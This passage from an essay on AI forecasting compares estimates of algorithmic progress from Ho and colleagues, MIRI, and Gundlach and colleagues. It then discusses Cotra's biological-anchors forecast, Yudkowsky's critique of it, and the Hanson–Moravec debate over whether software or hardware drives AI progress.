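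Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The main weakness is k, which they could estimate from only three families of four models each. If k is small, compute doesn't help much, and better algorithms have to explain more of the progress:

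| Models used to find k | k | Annual reduction, most capable models | Annual reduction, models with the best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 8 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 30 times |
| Average | 0.168 | 6 times | 9 times |

With statistical uncertainty included, their range for the most capable models is 1 to 50 times a year.

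The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much progress comes from software and how much from hardware. Frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms and data would add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed, so software's share is slightly more than half. But the 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

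### Why two estimates from the same month differ

Also in December 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated a 16- to 60-fold reduction per year for models released from 2023 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Much of the difference comes from which models each analysis follows. Ho and colleagues base their central estimate on the models that were most capable when they came out. MIRI draws a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently, and those improve faster. In the table, Ho and colleagues' own estimate also rises, from 6 times to 9 times, when they switch to the models with the best algorithms.

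MIRI is also measuring catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls. Developers who are catching up can copy methods that work and train on the answers of stronger models. Training on those answers, called distillation, makes a small model look very efficient if the count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models for this reason.

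MIRI explicitly includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so some of the computation apparently saved in training is instead done when the model is used. Developers may also have tuned newer models for well-known benchmarks, which would make both estimates too high.

The two analyses are closer than their headline figures suggest, since their ranges overlap between 16 and 50. The figure of 6 is more relevant to how quickly the frontier advances, while MIRI's is more relevant to how soon a smaller company can match last year's best model.

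Carlsmith's 10^15 is about the FLOP/s needed to run a system, and neither number measures how fast that requirement falls. If developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, training compute grows with the square of the size. A sixfold saving in training compute then makes the model only about 2.4 times smaller. The compute needed to run it falls by the same factor, though longer reasoning can cancel this gain.

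"Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word for much of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might come from better data, in which case it depends more on collecting, filtering and generating good examples than on new designs.

### Progress that depends on scale

Dividing credit between software and hardware assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they lack the data to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the largest improvement they studied saves a far larger proportion in large runs than in small ones.

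The researchers started from an estimate by Ho and others in 2024 that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where this gain came from, they trained small models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, but the improvements interacted. Including estimates from other research for tokenizers, data and mixtures of experts brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

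The missing progress seems to come mostly from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Before 2017 the standard network for language was the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which relies on attention, replaced it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017's models gives a factor of about 77.

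At the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their estimate is:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (balance of size and data) × 2.6 (other improvements) = about 3,400 times

The factor of 3.7 comes from 2022 research showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. This mistake also wasted more computing power as training runs grew. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

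If this is right, much of what looks like steady progress in software comes from a few ideas that help more as companies buy more hardware. Someone limited to 10^16 FLOPs would have gained only a factor of about 20 from a decade of better algorithms, compared with a factor of about 32 from better hardware.

It also makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is equally correct to say that it doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

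Limited hardware can also delay the discovery of an idea. An improvement that saves a lot of compute at large scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a researcher without a big computer has no reason to pursue it.

These results are uncertain because the experiments used tiny models, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the trend to far larger training runs. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the 352 a lot, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM. The total also falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

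Buying hardware is also not enough, despite the dependence on scale. If nobody had invented the Transformer, companies would not have achieved the 352-fold gain, however much compute they bought.

### From a brain's FLOP/s to a training run

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to correct the main fault in the older forecasts. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when people could afford to run a brain-sized system. She asked when they could afford to train one, which takes several steps:

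- take an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run a system as capable as a brain;
- estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs;
- decide how many seconds the model has to run before it can tell how well it did on each example;
- multiply the three together to get the total training compute;
- project when falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets will make that total affordable.

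For example, a model that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and processes each of 10^13 training examples once would need 10^28 FLOPs if each example lasts one second. If each lasts an hour, as it might when the model has to learn to plan, training would take 3.6 × 10^31 FLOPs. The brain estimate matters, but a tenfold change in it affects the total no more than a tenfold change in the number or length of the examples.

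Cotra combined several such calculations, which she called biological anchors. The smallest was based on a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOPs in its first 32 years. The largest added up the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history and came to more than 10^40 FLOPs. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

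### Yudkowsky's objection

In an essay written as partly imaginary conversations with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argues that knowing the brain's FLOP/s barely helps predict when people will build human-level AI. He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, but nobody knows where it starts or how quickly it falls.

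Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI arrives when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers use energy in a completely different way from brains. He says they will use computation in a completely different way too, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

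This argument is compatible with the claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who understood intelligence could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain. One of his reasons is that neurons are slow, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises something and must do a great deal in parallel. A fast chip can imitate many slow processors by simulating each in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. If he is right, Carlsmith's figure is more than enough, but we still can't use it to predict when someone will build such a mind.

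He also mentions a joke, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was about 30 years away, and so was Moravec's date in the 1990s. But Moravec had earlier given 10 years, then 20, then at least 35, so he doesn't fit the pattern well.

The analogy with watts is imperfect because training AI systems with more computation makes them more capable, while merely using more electricity does not. Ho and colleagues found that within each of Meta's model families, capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute. This makes computation a better basis for comparison, although it doesn't show that a network needs as much as a brain.

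Cotra had also anticipated part of the objection. She argued in her report that by the time one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. If so, her calculation gives a rough latest date, and new methods would only bring it forward. Yudkowsky answered that a route gives a latest date only if it works. He suspected that a larger version of GPT-3, trained the same way, would level off at about the ability one would expect of GPT-4.

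Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, in a somewhat different way. Every model that Ho and colleagues count as advancing the frontier after October 2024 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. One estimate is that this change helped about as much as using ten times the original training compute. Whether it is a new method or an improvement to the old one depends partly on definitions, and both sides can cite it as evidence.

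### Cotra's assumptions and what developers trained

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the same blog, compares the forecast with data up to 2025. Cotra closely predicted how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper. Her large error was in how quickly algorithms would improve. She had lengthened Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months to between two and three years, partly because she expected slower progress on a broad range of abilities than on a single benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model.

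Her assumption amounts to training becoming about 1.3 times more efficient each year, while Epoch AI measured a factor of 3. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7 and 243 times. According to the essay, effective compute, which combines gains in algorithms and hardware, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year rather than the expected 3.6. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the estimated date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

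That date agrees with what many people in AI now expect, but this doesn't show that it is right. A different measurement of algorithmic progress would change the date again, and Ho and colleagues' rate of 6 times a year would make it earlier. MIRI's rate of 16 to 60 times a year doesn't belong in the calculation, because Cotra's model requires the rate for abilities that no system has yet reached.

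Yudkowsky had already challenged the slow rate. He wrote that if it were right, a language model built with pre-2017 methods should match GPT-2 with only about twice GPT-2's compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would need far more, since they put the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times even at 2017 scale. Yudkowsky was right on this point, but his example also supports the idea that hardware and software are hard to separate, because the Transformer's advantage would be much smaller on a computer too slow for large models.

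Training runs have also tested the lifetime anchor. If the largest run took 10^23 FLOPs in 2020 and grew 3.6 times a year, it passed 10^24 in 2022, which is about what a brain performs in 32 years at Carlsmith's figure. It reaches about 2 × 10^26 in 2026, or 200 times as much. But the models of 2022 could not do everything a 32-year-old can, although they had seen far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

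So unless Carlsmith's figure is much too low, developers do not know how to turn computation into ability as efficiently as a growing brain does. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because evolution shaped the structure of a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts with random weights. Developers have made up for worse learning methods with more computation and data. That is why hardware has mattered so much to progress in software, even though the hardware needed to run a capable system came earlier.

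### Where extra effort pays

All of this evidence is consistent with the claim that software matters more, in the sense that fast hardware is not sufficient without it. Computers have been able to perform 10^15 FLOP/s since 2008, and for most of that time nobody had programs that could use them to do a person's work. The evidence only partly supports the claim that software also mattered more for when AI became capable. The arrival of hardware fast enough to run a brain-sized system was a poor guide to that timing, and Cotra's attempt to predict it went wrong mainly because algorithms improved faster than she expected, but the software arrived as training runs grew.

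The advice to put effort into software is harder to assess. Hanson pressed Moravec on this in 1998. If computing power really sets the pace, he said, funders should dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example in which human-level AI needs a million times the power of a researcher's current computer, the price of computing halves every year, and the total budget stays fixed:

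| Researchers kept | Year in which their computers are fast enough |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 19 |
| 125 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 |

Dismissing 99% of the researchers makes the hardware available only six years sooner, because its price is falling so quickly. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson answered that the example needed a production function relating the rate of successful experiments to both the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Without one, he noted, the best plan could even be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough.

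Researchers still don't have that formula, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest part of it. If the best ideas save more compute in larger training runs, then researchers and hardware make each other more productive, and whichever is scarcer is the better investment. A company with 100,000 idle chips would gain more from hiring researchers who could improve on the Transformer. A university group with good ideas and few chips may gain more from access to a large machine, because it might otherwise discard its best idea after a small test.
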